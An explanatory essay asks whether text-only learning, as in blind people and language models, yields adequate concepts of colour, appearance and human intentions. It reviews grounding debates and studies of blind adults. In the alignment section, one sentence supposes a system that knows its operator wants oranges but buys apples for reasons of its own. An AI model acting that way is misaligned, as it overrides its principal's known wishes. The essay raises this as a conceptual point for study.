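# What language-only learning can teach about human perception and intention

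## The question and the terms it needs

People blind from birth, who perceive at most a little light, learn about colour largely from what other people say. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text. A text-trained model is one whose training data contain no images, sound or robot data, so it learns about every subject only from words. Both cases bear on the old philosophical question of how much anyone can understand of a thing from words alone. They also bear on a newer question about whether an AI system that has only read about people can understand what they want, or whether it needs senses or a body to do so.

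Discussions of the older question often begin with marigolds. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, credit the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke with the thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that the word described their texture. Marina Bedny put the intuition more broadly in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021): the blind person picks up an arbitrary fact about marigolds and misses any deep understanding of colour. (Bedny thinks the intuition is wrong.)

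In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke describes a studious blind man who pores over books, questions his friends, and one day boasts that he knows what scarlet is. He says it is like the sound of a trumpet. Locke argues that a definition explains one word by several others, each standing for a different idea, so it works only for ideas with parts. The idea of red has no parts, and neither does the idea of a pineapple's taste, so a person can get them only through the right sense. A blind man can understand the word "statue" from a description because touch has already given him the idea of shape, but no description, however exact, will make him understand "rainbow". Locke accepts that someone who hears that pineapple resembles tastes he already knows gets some way towards the idea of its taste, though never to the taste itself.

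Nearly three hundred years later, the philosopher Frank Jackson invented a character who knows far more than Locke's blind man. In the 1982 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she knows all of a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including the causal relations among things and the functions they serve. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson held that she learns something then, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Philosophers still argue over that conclusion, but the case is useful without it because it separates two things that Locke's anecdote combines.

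Mary lacks the experience of seeing red, so on her first day outside she might not be able to tell a red door from a green one by looking. But she has the facts and whatever she can infer from them: that tomatoes and fire engines look alike to most people, that orange lies between red and yellow, and that a driver with a certain kind of colour blindness will have trouble at a traffic light. A concept is adequate if it supports the judgments and inferences a task requires, including those about new cases, whether or not the experience comes with it. By that standard, Mary's concept of red is adequate for nearly everything except telling colours by eye and knowing what red is like. Locke's blind man had neither the experience nor the inferences. Mary is fictional, but blind adults can show that real people have the inferences without the experience. The earlier studies that Kim and colleagues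 review found that blind adults know, for instance, that red is closer to orange than to blue.

Having a concept is also different from applying it to a particular situation, and from acting on it. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. She may know which colours go together, and so have the concept. To apply it, she must find out from a sighted friend or a label in the collar that this shirt is the red one. Even then, she may still wear it with the green trousers. Someone who sees only the mismatched outfit can't tell which step went wrong, and the same is true of someone who sees only a machine's wrong move.

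### Grounding and embodiment

Grounding is a link between a word or internal state and the thing it stands for, made through perception, action or another causal route. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts and, on stronger definitions, has needs and can be harmed. The two overlap, but a model connected to a camera on a wall would have some grounding and hardly any embodiment. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) places the study of how concepts get their meaning within a wider field concerned with body, environment and situation, and adds that factors beyond the body can help to ground a concept.

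Critics give two arguments that text alone cannot teach meaning. The first is the "symbol grounding problem", which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. He argued that if symbols connect only to other symbols, nothing connects any of them to the world. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, distinguishes direct grounding, through senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through verbal description, and treats indirect grounding as dependent on direct grounding. A person can learn a new word from a definition because some of the words in it already connect to things the person has seen or handled. A language model has no such words to start from. This affects at least 95 per cent of the vocabulary, since only function words like "if" have no referent. In an example from Friedrich and colleagues, a model produces "red" because the word appears near "apple", and "red"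 is, for the model, only a position relative to words like "apple", "sunrise", "wine" and "communist". The second argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker is trying to communicate, in a 2020 paper quoted by Pavlick (2023) in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. Training on text supplies the forms without the speakers' purposes, so in their view it cannot teach meaning, even in principle.

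Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, replies to each version separately. On communication, she draws on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol's meaning lies mostly in its role in thought and inference. Someone who invents a private notation to work out a problem means something by it, even without intending to communicate it to anyone. If meaning can lie in the relations among concepts, then whether a model has any depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which researchers can examine. On perception, she points out that "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" has a meaning even before that baby exists. She also notes that almost none of her readers have met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can still refer to her because a causal chain connects them to her through her granddaughter. The same sort of chain would connect a model trained on what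 people wrote about red things to the things themselves. Pavlick claims only that informed people can disagree and that the lack of grounding does not disqualify the models in advance.

Blind people's knowledge of colour cannot decide between these positions by itself. Harnad can answer that a blind adult has thousands of directly grounded words (warm, smooth, loud, near) that an explanation of colour can build on, and that the model has none. Pavlick can answer that, for both the blind adult and the model, the chain from "red" to red things runs through other people. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "causal route". But Harnad also separates what a system can do from whether it feels like anything to understand, and he calls what GPT-4 can do astounding. Experiments can measure what a system can do, which is what matters most to someone who wants to know whether a machine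 will grasp a request.

### Intention, goal and intent alignment

A goal is a state of affairs that someone acts to bring about. An intention is a commitment to do a particular thing, usually as a means to a goal. A woman whose goal is to catch the 8.10 train may intend to skip breakfast. An observer who sees her walk past the kitchen might correctly infer this intention but wrongly assume that her goal is to lose weight. "What she wants" is broader than either term because it includes preferences she is not acting on, such as wanting nobody to wake the baby.

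The alignment researcher Paul Christiano built a definition on that last, loose notion in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment." The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. An aligned system can also misjudge whether to ask first, a decision that depends on how much the choice matters to H, how sure the system already is, and how annoying the question would be.

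Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, and both parts of it cause problems. It is hard to say what a machine is "trying" to do, because we cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, for example, but people do not aim to maximise it. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic.

A system needs some concept of a person who wants things before it can count as trying to serve that person. Christiano allows that if an assistant cannot even recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. Beyond that minimum, better concepts may make an assistant more useful without making it more aligned, since an assistant with a poor grasp of people could mean well and still be useless. The apple buyer has the concept of wanting but is mistaken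 about what H wants, and acts in good faith on that mistake. A system that knew H wanted oranges and bought apples for reasons of its own would fail only to act on what it knew, and it is not obvious how eyes or hands would help with that.

### The argument under test

The reasoning that leads from blindness to machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People blind from birth gain adequate visual concepts through language.
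2. Text-trained models get the same evidence.
3. Language conveys intentions at least as well as it conveys colours.
4. So text-trained models can form adequate concepts of intentions.

The claim about intentions is initially appealing because nobody sees an intention the way sighted people see yellow. Everyone has to infer intentions from what people do and say, and people constantly explain themselves, including in letters, court records, novels and complaints. But people rarely say what they expect a listener to take for granted. Someone who asks for a hot bath does not add that it should not scald. If people can leave such things out because they have similar bodies, text may have the least information about what a learner without a body most needs to know.

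The argument assumes shared evidence, but it also needs to assume shared powers of inference, because the same evidence yields the same concepts only if learners can make the same use of it. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott quotes researchers on blindness, including Bedny, who hold that people incorporate what they hear into intuitive theories, or everyday causal understandings of the world, and that text-analysis programs do not. If so, blind people's success would depend as much on inference as on language, and a model could read every sentence they ever heard and still learn less.

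Different cases test different parts of the argument. Blind adults' knowledge of how animals look and what colours objects are tests whether language gives people adequate visual concepts. Comparisons between models and people on colour, sound and taste test whether text holds the same evidence and whether a model can use it. A model's errors about the senses and the body are as informative here as its successes. To test the claim that language conveys intentions well, researchers can study people who have never made a certain movement or facial expression, people who have never felt pain, and blind and deaf children as they come to understand other minds. Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by asking a model what a character in a story believes or intends, or by having it infer what someone wants when that person's concepts differ from its own. The security tests of 2026 in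 which models misjudged their situation are relevant to applying a concept and acting on it, which the argument does not mention.

### A blind adult and a text-trained model

The argument's central comparison has critics. Trott discusses the two kinds of learner together but warns that he is not claiming they are comparable, and he refers readers to an essay in which Bender explains why the analogy is a bad one. The differences are large. A blind adult knows from touch and hearing what shape, distance, warmth and weight are. Her body gets tired and hungry and can be hurt, so she has wants of her own to reason from. She also learned her language in conversation, where she could ask what a word meant while holding the object, and where people corrected her. A text-trained model learns from the written record of other people's exchanges, and most of its training is over before it holds a conversation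 as a chatbot.

The model does have far more text to learn from than a person does. Pavlick notes that neural networks, which include language models, need many orders of magnitude more training data than a human being could plausibly receive. A model's training data can include more sentences about marigolds than anyone could read in a lifetime, including many by botanists and painters.

These differences make failures hard to interpret. When a text-trained model does worse than people at a question about colour, the cause could be its lack of vision or a weaker way of learning. A clean experiment would train two models on identical language and give only one of them perceptual input. Pavlick reports that she and her colleagues tried this and found no measurable difference, but were not satisfied because they had to restrict the language to cooking videos and might have combined the words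 and pictures badly. She does not count the result in her own favour. Success is easier to interpret, because if a system trained only on text gives the same answers as people, then text was enough for those answers.

That inference depends on the system having learned only from text, and researchers make different assumptions about whether this is true of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Harnad treats it as a purely verbal system with no sensorimotor grounding. OpenAI described it at release as accepting images as well as text, so some studies class it as a model with visual training. A correct answer about colour from GPT-4 is therefore weaker evidence of what text alone can teach than the same answer from its text-only predecessor, GPT-3. Today's leading models are multimodal, meaning they learned from text along with images, sound or other sensory data, so the clearer evidence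 tends to come from older systems. Multimodal training does not settle the question about bodies because, as Trott observes, the grounding it adds is mostly visual, and much of what people know comes from touch, taste and smell and from doing things in the world.

### How researchers compare what two groups know

Nobody can inspect a concept of red directly, so researchers ask which items in a domain seem similar and which seem different. The resulting pattern is the domain's similarity structure, and they can compare it across groups.

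Suppose, for example, that people rate the similarity of every pair among four colours from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical), and a model does the same. The pairs are then ranked from least to most similar.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | .80 | 6 | .90 | 6 |
| red–green | .20 | 2 | .30 | 3 |
| red–blue | .25 | 3 | .20 | 2 |
| orange–green | .35 | 4 | .40 | 4 |
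| orange–blue | .10 | 1 | .15 | 1 |
| green–blue | .50 | 5 | .60 | 5 |

The model's numbers run higher than people's for five of the six pairs. That could reflect nothing more than a habit of using the top of the scale, which is why researchers often compare the ranks and ignore the ratings themselves. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It equals 1 when two orderings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and is near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. With n pairs, no ties, and d for the difference between the two ranks of a pair,

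ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the orderings are the same except that red–green and red–blue are swapped. Each pair contributes a squared difference of 1, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about .94.

To check whether a correlation that high could arise by luck, we can shuffle the colour names in the model's table and compute it again. Four names allow 24 arrangements, and only the original one gives .94 or more, so a random arrangement would do as well about once in 24 tries. That is weak evidence, and real studies use more items. Kim and colleagues had blind and sighted adults sort the names of 30 animals into piles. For each participant, a pair of animals scored 1 if both were in the same pile and 0 if not, and averaging these scores over a group gave a similarity value for each of the 435 pairs. The researchers then correlated the blind group's table with the sighted group's and compared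 the result with the correlations from 1,000 random scramblings of one table.

A high correlation shows agreement only about the distances among concepts, and a learner could have every distance right and still be unable to pick the red shirt out of a drawer. Averages also hide disagreement within a group, so Kim and colleagues compared each sighted participant with the average of the other sighted participants, and each blind participant with the sighted average. Sighted people do not agree perfectly about what a sloth is shaped like, and it would be unreasonable to expect a blind person or a model to agree with them more than they agree with one another.

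## What people born blind know about how animals look

Blind children start to say "look" and "see" at about two and a half, often as early as sighted children do. In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman (1984) studied what these words meant to a three-year-old blind girl, whom later papers call Kelli. They compared her with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

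When the experimenters said "touch the table", the children usually tapped or banged it. When they said "look at the table", the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. They did this even when told to look with their hands, and some pressed their palms together as if praying. Kelli, who was blind, kept her head still and ran her hands over the whole surface. When told "touch the table but don't look at it", she banged it, and when told she could now look, she explored it. Landau later reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box* that blind children who heard "look up" reached upwards, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. For both groups, "look" meant exploring with the sense they mainly used.

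Kelli also knew that other people look at things in a different way than she did. If someone asked her to let her mother touch a thing, she put it in her mother's hand, but to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show her mother the back of her trousers. When she had to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put her body in the way. At three, she understood that seeing works at a distance and in a direction, and that a barrier stops it.

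How she learned this is less obvious. Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of Kelli and her mother, first checking whether her mother said "look" and "see" when Kelli had something within reach. She did, but she used almost every other common verb in the same circumstances. The grammar was more informative. Her mother would say "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home". Verbs of perception can take a whole clause because people perceive events as well as objects. Together, sentence patterns and the nearness of objects were enough to distinguish each common verb from the rest. Learning from these clues differs from the two ways Locke had considered for words to convey a sensory idea, definition and comparison.

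Kelli was one child, although Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the "look" experiments with a totally blind boy of three, who also used his hands. Larger samples show that sight does affect which words come early. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, used parents' checklists to compare 40 blind children with several thousand sighted ones, and found the blind children about half a year behind in vocabulary. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, then removed that overall delay from the comparison by pairing each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The groups were about equally likely to say ten words for sounds and hearing ("moo", "loud") and ten abstract ones ("think", "tomorrow"). For ten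 highly visual words, including "see", "dark" and the main colour terms, the sighted children were 7.08 times likelier to say them. (The figure is a ratio of odds from a statistical model, so it does not mean that seven times as many sighted children said "blue".)

Even so, some blind children were saying colour words at 16 months. Parents may also have under-reported such words because they assumed a blind toddler was unlikely to be saying "blue". Campbell and colleagues suggest that blind children may prioritise more useful words.

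The results for deaf toddlers are harder to interpret, because many of them lack early access to language as well as sound. Twenty children with cochlear implants (devices that give partial hearing) were less likely than hearing children to say words of all three kinds, especially abstract words. Deaf children learning American Sign Language were more than six times as likely to produce signs for visual things as signs for auditory ones, whether they had signed from birth or started later. But children as young as 18 months produced signs such as "hear". So in both groups, the missing sense delays some words but doesn't prevent children from learning them.

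People can use a word without knowing its meaning in detail. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) tested this detailed knowledge by asking 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity of meaning. The task took each person six to eight hours and included fake pairs, such as "to carrot" and "to potato", to check attention. For verbs of looking, the blind group's average ratings correlated at .81 with those of a separate sighted reference group, and the sighted group's at .84. For verbs of light, such as "sparkle", the correlations were .93 and .91. Both groups separated long, intense looks ("stare", "gawk") from brief ones ("peek", "glance"). They also arranged verbs of light by brightness, which grouped "flash" with "blaze", and by steadiness, which grouped it with "twinkle".

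In *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, Bao and Hasson (2024) found subtler differences in the same ratings. They represented each verb by 300 numerical features derived from the words that occur near it in text, and searched for the features that best predicted blind and sighted people's judgments. For verbs of light, the two groups' features were nearly the same. For sighted people, the features that predicted judgments of "see" and "look" overlapped with those for "learn" and "discover", but for blind people they hardly did. Perhaps sighted people think of finding out as partly a matter of seeing. Bao and Hasson held back no ratings to test the features they chose, so the contrast is only suggestive.

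### Sorting animals by their looks

Blind children often hear about people looking at things. They hear less about what a hippopotamus looks like, and few blind people have touched one. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 adults blind from birth at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, along with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. A second sighted group of 35 people took part online. Ten ordered animals by size, ten ordered them by height, and 15 picked the odd one out by shape. The researchers used their answers as the sighted standard for each of those tasks.

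The blind participants used Braille cards with animal names to order 13 animals by size and 15 by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, then described each pile. In an odd-one-out task, they heard three names and chose the animal whose shape differed most from the others. In another task, they said whether an animal had scales, feathers, skin or fur.

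The two groups' average orderings by size and height were nearly identical, but individual blind participants agreed with the sighted much less. A typical blind participant gave about 50 per cent of the animals the same size rank as the online group did, compared with 81 per cent for a typical sighted participant in the laboratory. For height, the figures were 30 and 62 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears above cows.

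Sorting gave a similar picture for texture and a much worse one for colour:

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | A sighted person with other sighted people | A blind person with sighted people | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .60 | .46 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .74 | .44 | .17 |
| Colour | .35 | .53 | .12 | .47 |

The first column of figures gives the rank correlations between group averages. The next two give averages over individuals, on a correlation scale stretched slightly to make them easier to compare. Blind individuals differed reliably from sighted ones on texture and colour, but not on shape. Nobody in the blind group sorted colours as the sighted did.

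The last column is evidence about how blind people learn what animals look like. One hypothesis is that they remember descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". If so, they should do best on whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. The alternative is that they infer an animal's looks from the kind of animal it is. They know that a crow is a bird and that birds have feathers and wings, so they can infer that crows have them without being told. If this is right, they should do best on the features that an animal's kind predicts most reliably, even if those are hard to describe.

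To measure ease of description, Kim and colleagues took the words that sighted people used for their own piles and calculated Simpson's Diversity Index,

D = Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where nᵢ is the number of times word i came up and N is the total number of words. D is the chance that two words picked at random from the list are the same. If ten people each label a pile with one word and all say "white", D is 1. If five say "white" and five say "pale", it is (20 + 20)/90, or .44, and if all ten choose different words it is 0. Colour came out far ahead of texture and shape, with most people settling on labels such as "white" or "black and white". Their labels for shape were long and varied, and often fitted several piles equally well.

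The blind and sighted groups disagreed most about colour, the easiest dimension to put into words, and agreed most about shape, the hardest. Learning from descriptions predicts the opposite, but only if people mention animals' colours when they talk, and that assumption became the weak point of the argument.

### What the mistakes have in common

Blind participants' mistakes are better evidence for inference, because they follow a pattern. When asked about skin, half of them chose fur for the hippo, 45 per cent for the rhino and 30 per cent for the elephant, while nearly all the sighted participants chose skin. Most mammals have fur, so anyone inferring an animal's covering from the fact that it is a mammal would get these animals wrong. Blind participants were no more likely than sighted ones to say that birds have fur. They were more likely to say that sharks have scales, as one would expect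 of a fish. Here inference was more accurate than sight, because sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, and 75 per cent of the sighted participants chose skin.

In the odd-one-out task, shape and kind suggested different answers. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65 per cent of sighted people picked the parrot, which lacks the long neck and legs of the other two, while 63 per cent of blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Given a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, most sighted people picked the wolf and most blind people picked the gorilla.

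The blind group treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds, so their inference involved more than looking up a category. If they had copied every feature from the bat's nearest relative, they would have given it a mammal's shape too. They seem to have used different facts for different features, inferring fur from the bat's being a mammal and wings from its way of life.

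People born blind relied on how closely animals are related even when sorting them by colour, where it doesn't help. Their colour groupings correlated weakly but reliably (.21) with the animals' evolutionary relatedness. For sighted people the correlation was close to zero, as expected, since distantly related animals such as sheep, swans and polar bears are all white.

Locke's point that touch gives a blind person the idea of shape but not of colour could also explain the gap between the two. Kim and colleagues concede that their data cannot fully rule this out, although they cite evidence that blind people understand a good deal about colour in general. However, Locke's point does not explain the belief that hippos are furry, since blind people can also tell fur from bare skin by touch.

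Some of the gap may have nothing to do with appearance. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar overall, and as individuals they also differed from the sighted when sorting animals by diet, which no one learns just by looking at a picture. The researchers never directly tested which animals people thought were related, although the inference hypothesis depends on it.

A newer experiment with a different method points the same way. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to convey words by silent gesture and then list the features of the same things. The blind group included people who lost their sight early in life and some who could perceive light. The blind participants produced fewer gestures than the sighted for animals and for large objects such as bridges,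 but not for things people handle, such as spoons. Their feature lists broadly matched those of the sighted but differed in the finer details, especially for animals.

### The dispute over word statistics

The first published objection was that people might not need inference at all. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan used programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words surround which. The programs give each word a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Griffin, Wahab and Newell had already proposed, in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* (2013), that words for similar-looking things tend to occur in similar contexts. Lewis and colleagues compared the list for "shark" with the lists for "skin" and "feathers", for instance, to see which was closer.

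They reported that similarities derived from text correlated with human sorting by shape, texture and colour, and predicted an animal's skin type well above chance. The programs learned less about colour than about shape, as did the blind participants. They also recovered part of the animals' family tree, so even if blind people infer an animal's appearance from its kind, they could have learned the kinds from word statistics. For Bedny's verbs of light, the programs' similarities correlated at .63 with blind people's judgments and .59 with sighted people's, well below the .90 correlation between the two groups.

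In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of what blind people know about appearance, and that blind people may well learn from it which animals are related. But they objected to the proposed way of learning. On every dimension, blind and sighted people resembled each other more than they resembled the program, which matched people on shape but, by Kim and colleagues' reading, not on texture. The program also made mistakes that no person makes, such as giving goldfish feathers. A blind person who thinks hippos are furry is applying a sensible generalisation about mammals, but it is hard to think of one about fish that would give goldfish feathers.

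The distinction between statistics and inference is less sharp than this exchange suggests. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* points out that a program with no explicit procedure for inference can still contain knowledge that people reached by inference, because that knowledge leaves patterns in what they write. If writers treat ostriches as birds in many small ways, some of the conclusion is already in the text. The programs Lewis and colleagues used made errors that suggest they recovered only part of this knowledge.

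The second objection challenged the assumption behind the colour result. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the colours used to describe the 30 animals. For 23 of them, the most common colour was not the typical one, and only a quarter of all colour mentions were typical. People say "white elephant" more often than "grey elephant", since there is little point in telling listeners what they already know. How easily sighted people name a colour when a researcher asks is therefore a poor guide to what they say otherwise, and blind people who learned only from descriptions would also be bad at animal colours.

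Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference hypothesis circular. Someone has to learn that an ostrich is a bird before reasoning from that fact, and probably learns it by being told. The researchers think description and inference depend on each other, and that neither comes first.

*Reply to Ostarek et al* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) examines where the odd colours came from. Some were exceptions that people mention because they are unusual, such as black sheep. Others came from names like the Red Lion Hotel and the Pink Panther, or from the claim that hippos make pink milk. Someone who only counted how often each colour was mentioned with an animal would learn the wrong colours. Yet blind participants, though uncertain, named an animal's typical colour more often than an untypical one, so they must have been interpreting what they heard. For example, a listener who hears "This crow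 is white" learns about one crow and can also infer that crows are usually some other colour.

Ostarek and colleagues have the stronger argument about colour. People rarely state an animal's typical colour, so blind people's trouble with colour doesn't count against learning from descriptions. Blind people's systematic mistakes about fur, scales and shape still count as evidence of inference. The charge of circularity seems weaker, because people can learn about kinds of animals from others' words and still reach conclusions that nobody has stated. The subtitle data do rule out a learner who assumes that the colour mentioned most often is the typical one.

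### An animal nobody has heard of

The accounts differ most over animals new to the learner. In their reply to Lewis, Kim and colleagues imagine "florbs", which the listener knows only to be a type of bird. A listener who infers from kind will conclude at once that florbs have feathers and wings. She will have no reason to expect any one colour, and if florbs are bald, she will be wrong about them the way blind people are wrong about hippos.

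A learner who relies on remembered descriptions knows nothing about a florb's body until somebody describes it to her. Even then she knows only what she was told, so if the speaker mentioned only its blue feet, she still doesn't know what the rest of its body looks like.

A program that works purely from word statistics can't place a word it has never encountered in relation to other words. Its answers about "florb" improve as the word appears in sentences about nests, eggs and migration, which place it near "robin" and so near "feathers". But if every sentence about florbs described people keeping them in tanks and feeding them flakes, and just one mentioned that they were birds, the statistics would shift the program's answers towards fins and scales. Someone who inferred florbs' appearance from their kind would still conclude that they have feathers.

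None of the four letters reports a test like this. It would be fairer than testing people on the 30 familiar animals, because years of talk about those animals have mixed all three sources together. The 2019 programs would be poor stand-ins for current language models, which can take a definition as part of the question. Kim and colleagues expected models to learn appearance from text better if they made inferences, explicitly or not, such as that bears have fur because lions do.

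## How people born blind work out the colours of things

The blind adults who sorted animals did worse on colour than on shape or texture, but people born blind know a good deal about how colours relate to one another. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, gave nine colour names to 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind since early infancy, 16 had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of names by similarity, treating two colours as similar if they blended into each other. Marmor turned these rankings into maps using multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them fit people's judgments as closely as possible. On all three groups' maps, the names formed a circle from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet, and back to red. The map for the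 students blind since early infancy differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

Someone who had only memorised the order of the rainbow would put red and violet at opposite ends. Five of the blind students said they had thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel, but their map was no better than that of the ten who hadn't. When Marmor asked how they had learned about colours, most mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or talk about how to dress to please sighted people.

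The blind students varied much more than the sighted students. The group's map accounted for over half the variation in the rankings of every sighted student, but of only seven of the 16 blind students. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found a larger gap, with every totally blind participant outside the range of people with normal colour vision. In an early report of their work, which Marmor describes, six people born blind separated warm colours from cool ones, but their answers showed almost no trace of the colour circle. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show the range of what blind adults know. Both sets of results suggest that people born blind generally know that red is closer to orange than to green, but that only some know the finer order.

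Shepard and Cooper also tested people with three types of colour blindness. When these participants ranked the colour names alone, the map was the ordinary circle. When they ranked colour samples, the circle was lost because red and green came out close together. They knew that red and green differ, but couldn't see that difference in the samples. Marmor made the same distinction for the blind students, who had learned how colour names relate to one another but wouldn't be able to point to the colours those names stand for if they suddenly gained sight.

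People also associate colours with other qualities. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021) asked 12 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to place nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, reanalysed the answers and found the two groups' associations remarkably similar, though blind individuals again agreed less with one another. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, had people match musical tones to colour names. The blind participants chose much as the sighted did, except that their choices did not differ between red and green.

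A reader could learn that blue is a cold colour from sentences that never put the two words together. Van Paridon and Lupyan tested this with a word-statistics program trained on fiction. They deleted every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the tested adjectives, such as "his lips were blue with cold", and the program's match with people's ratings hardly changed. Then they deleted sentences containing the words that people offer as links between such pairs, like "ice" for blue and cold, and the match became clearly worse. This deletion removed 31 per cent of the text but reduced the match more than another that removed 80 per cent, so a shortage of text can't explain the result. The experiment cannot establish that blind people learn colour associations this way.

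Blind people can know the colours of objects without using them to judge which objects are similar. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. Yet they did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups, whereas sighted people's similarity judgments did depend on it. A sighted shopper tells lemons from limes by colour, but a blind shopper can feel and smell them, and so has little use for their colour. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim found a milder difference of the same kind. Blind and sighted adults largely agreed on when it sounds natural to call one thing "redder" than another, but how similar the two things' colours were mattered more to the sighted adults.

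### Which things vary in colour

In the marigold story, a blind person learns the colour of a thing without gaining any understanding of colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults for the common colours of 54 things. Some were natural, such as lemons, and others were artefacts (things people make), including cars, whose colour doesn't affect what they do, and stop signs, whose colour does.

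The blind participants agreed much less than the sighted about the colours of things. Only about half of them called carrots orange, while all the sighted did. In an early abstract of the work, Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues had predicted that blind people would more readily learn colour information that has a causal role. This was wrong for the names of colours, because the gap in agreement was about as large for stop signs, whose colour matters to their function, as for cars.

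The prediction did much better when the questions concerned kinds of thing. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind, picked at random, were to be the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars probably wouldn't. To check that people weren't calling natural things uniform in every respect, the researchers also asked how likely two strangers were to use an object for the same purpose. The pattern reversed, with people expecting strangers to do the same thing with a car but not with a leaf. Another group rated how much each artefact's colour matters to its function. The more it mattered, the more both blind and sighted participants expected two examples to match in colour, with correlations of .60 and .55.

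The one remaining difference was that blind participants expected the colours of familiar natural things to be somewhat less uniform than sighted participants did. This difference vanished when the researchers asked about invented things, so it probably came from uncertainty about particular fruits and animals rather than a different idea of how nature works.

The invented objects provide the kind of test that the dispute over animals lacked, because participants could not rely on remembered descriptions. Participants imagined an explorer on an island who finds objects that nobody has described before, including new gems and cleaning devices, according to Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society. They had to judge from the kind of object alone whether a second example would be the same colour as the first. The two groups gave nearly identical answers.

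The researchers also asked why things have the colours they do. Blind and sighted people gave similar kinds of reasons, as classified by coders who did not know who had given each answer. One participant explained that white wedding dresses traditionally stand for purity, but that a bride who wants a green one can have it. A reason could be sensible even when the colour was wrong. For example, polar bears might be white for camouflage or, according to some blind participants, black to absorb heat (Johns Hopkins University press release, 2021).

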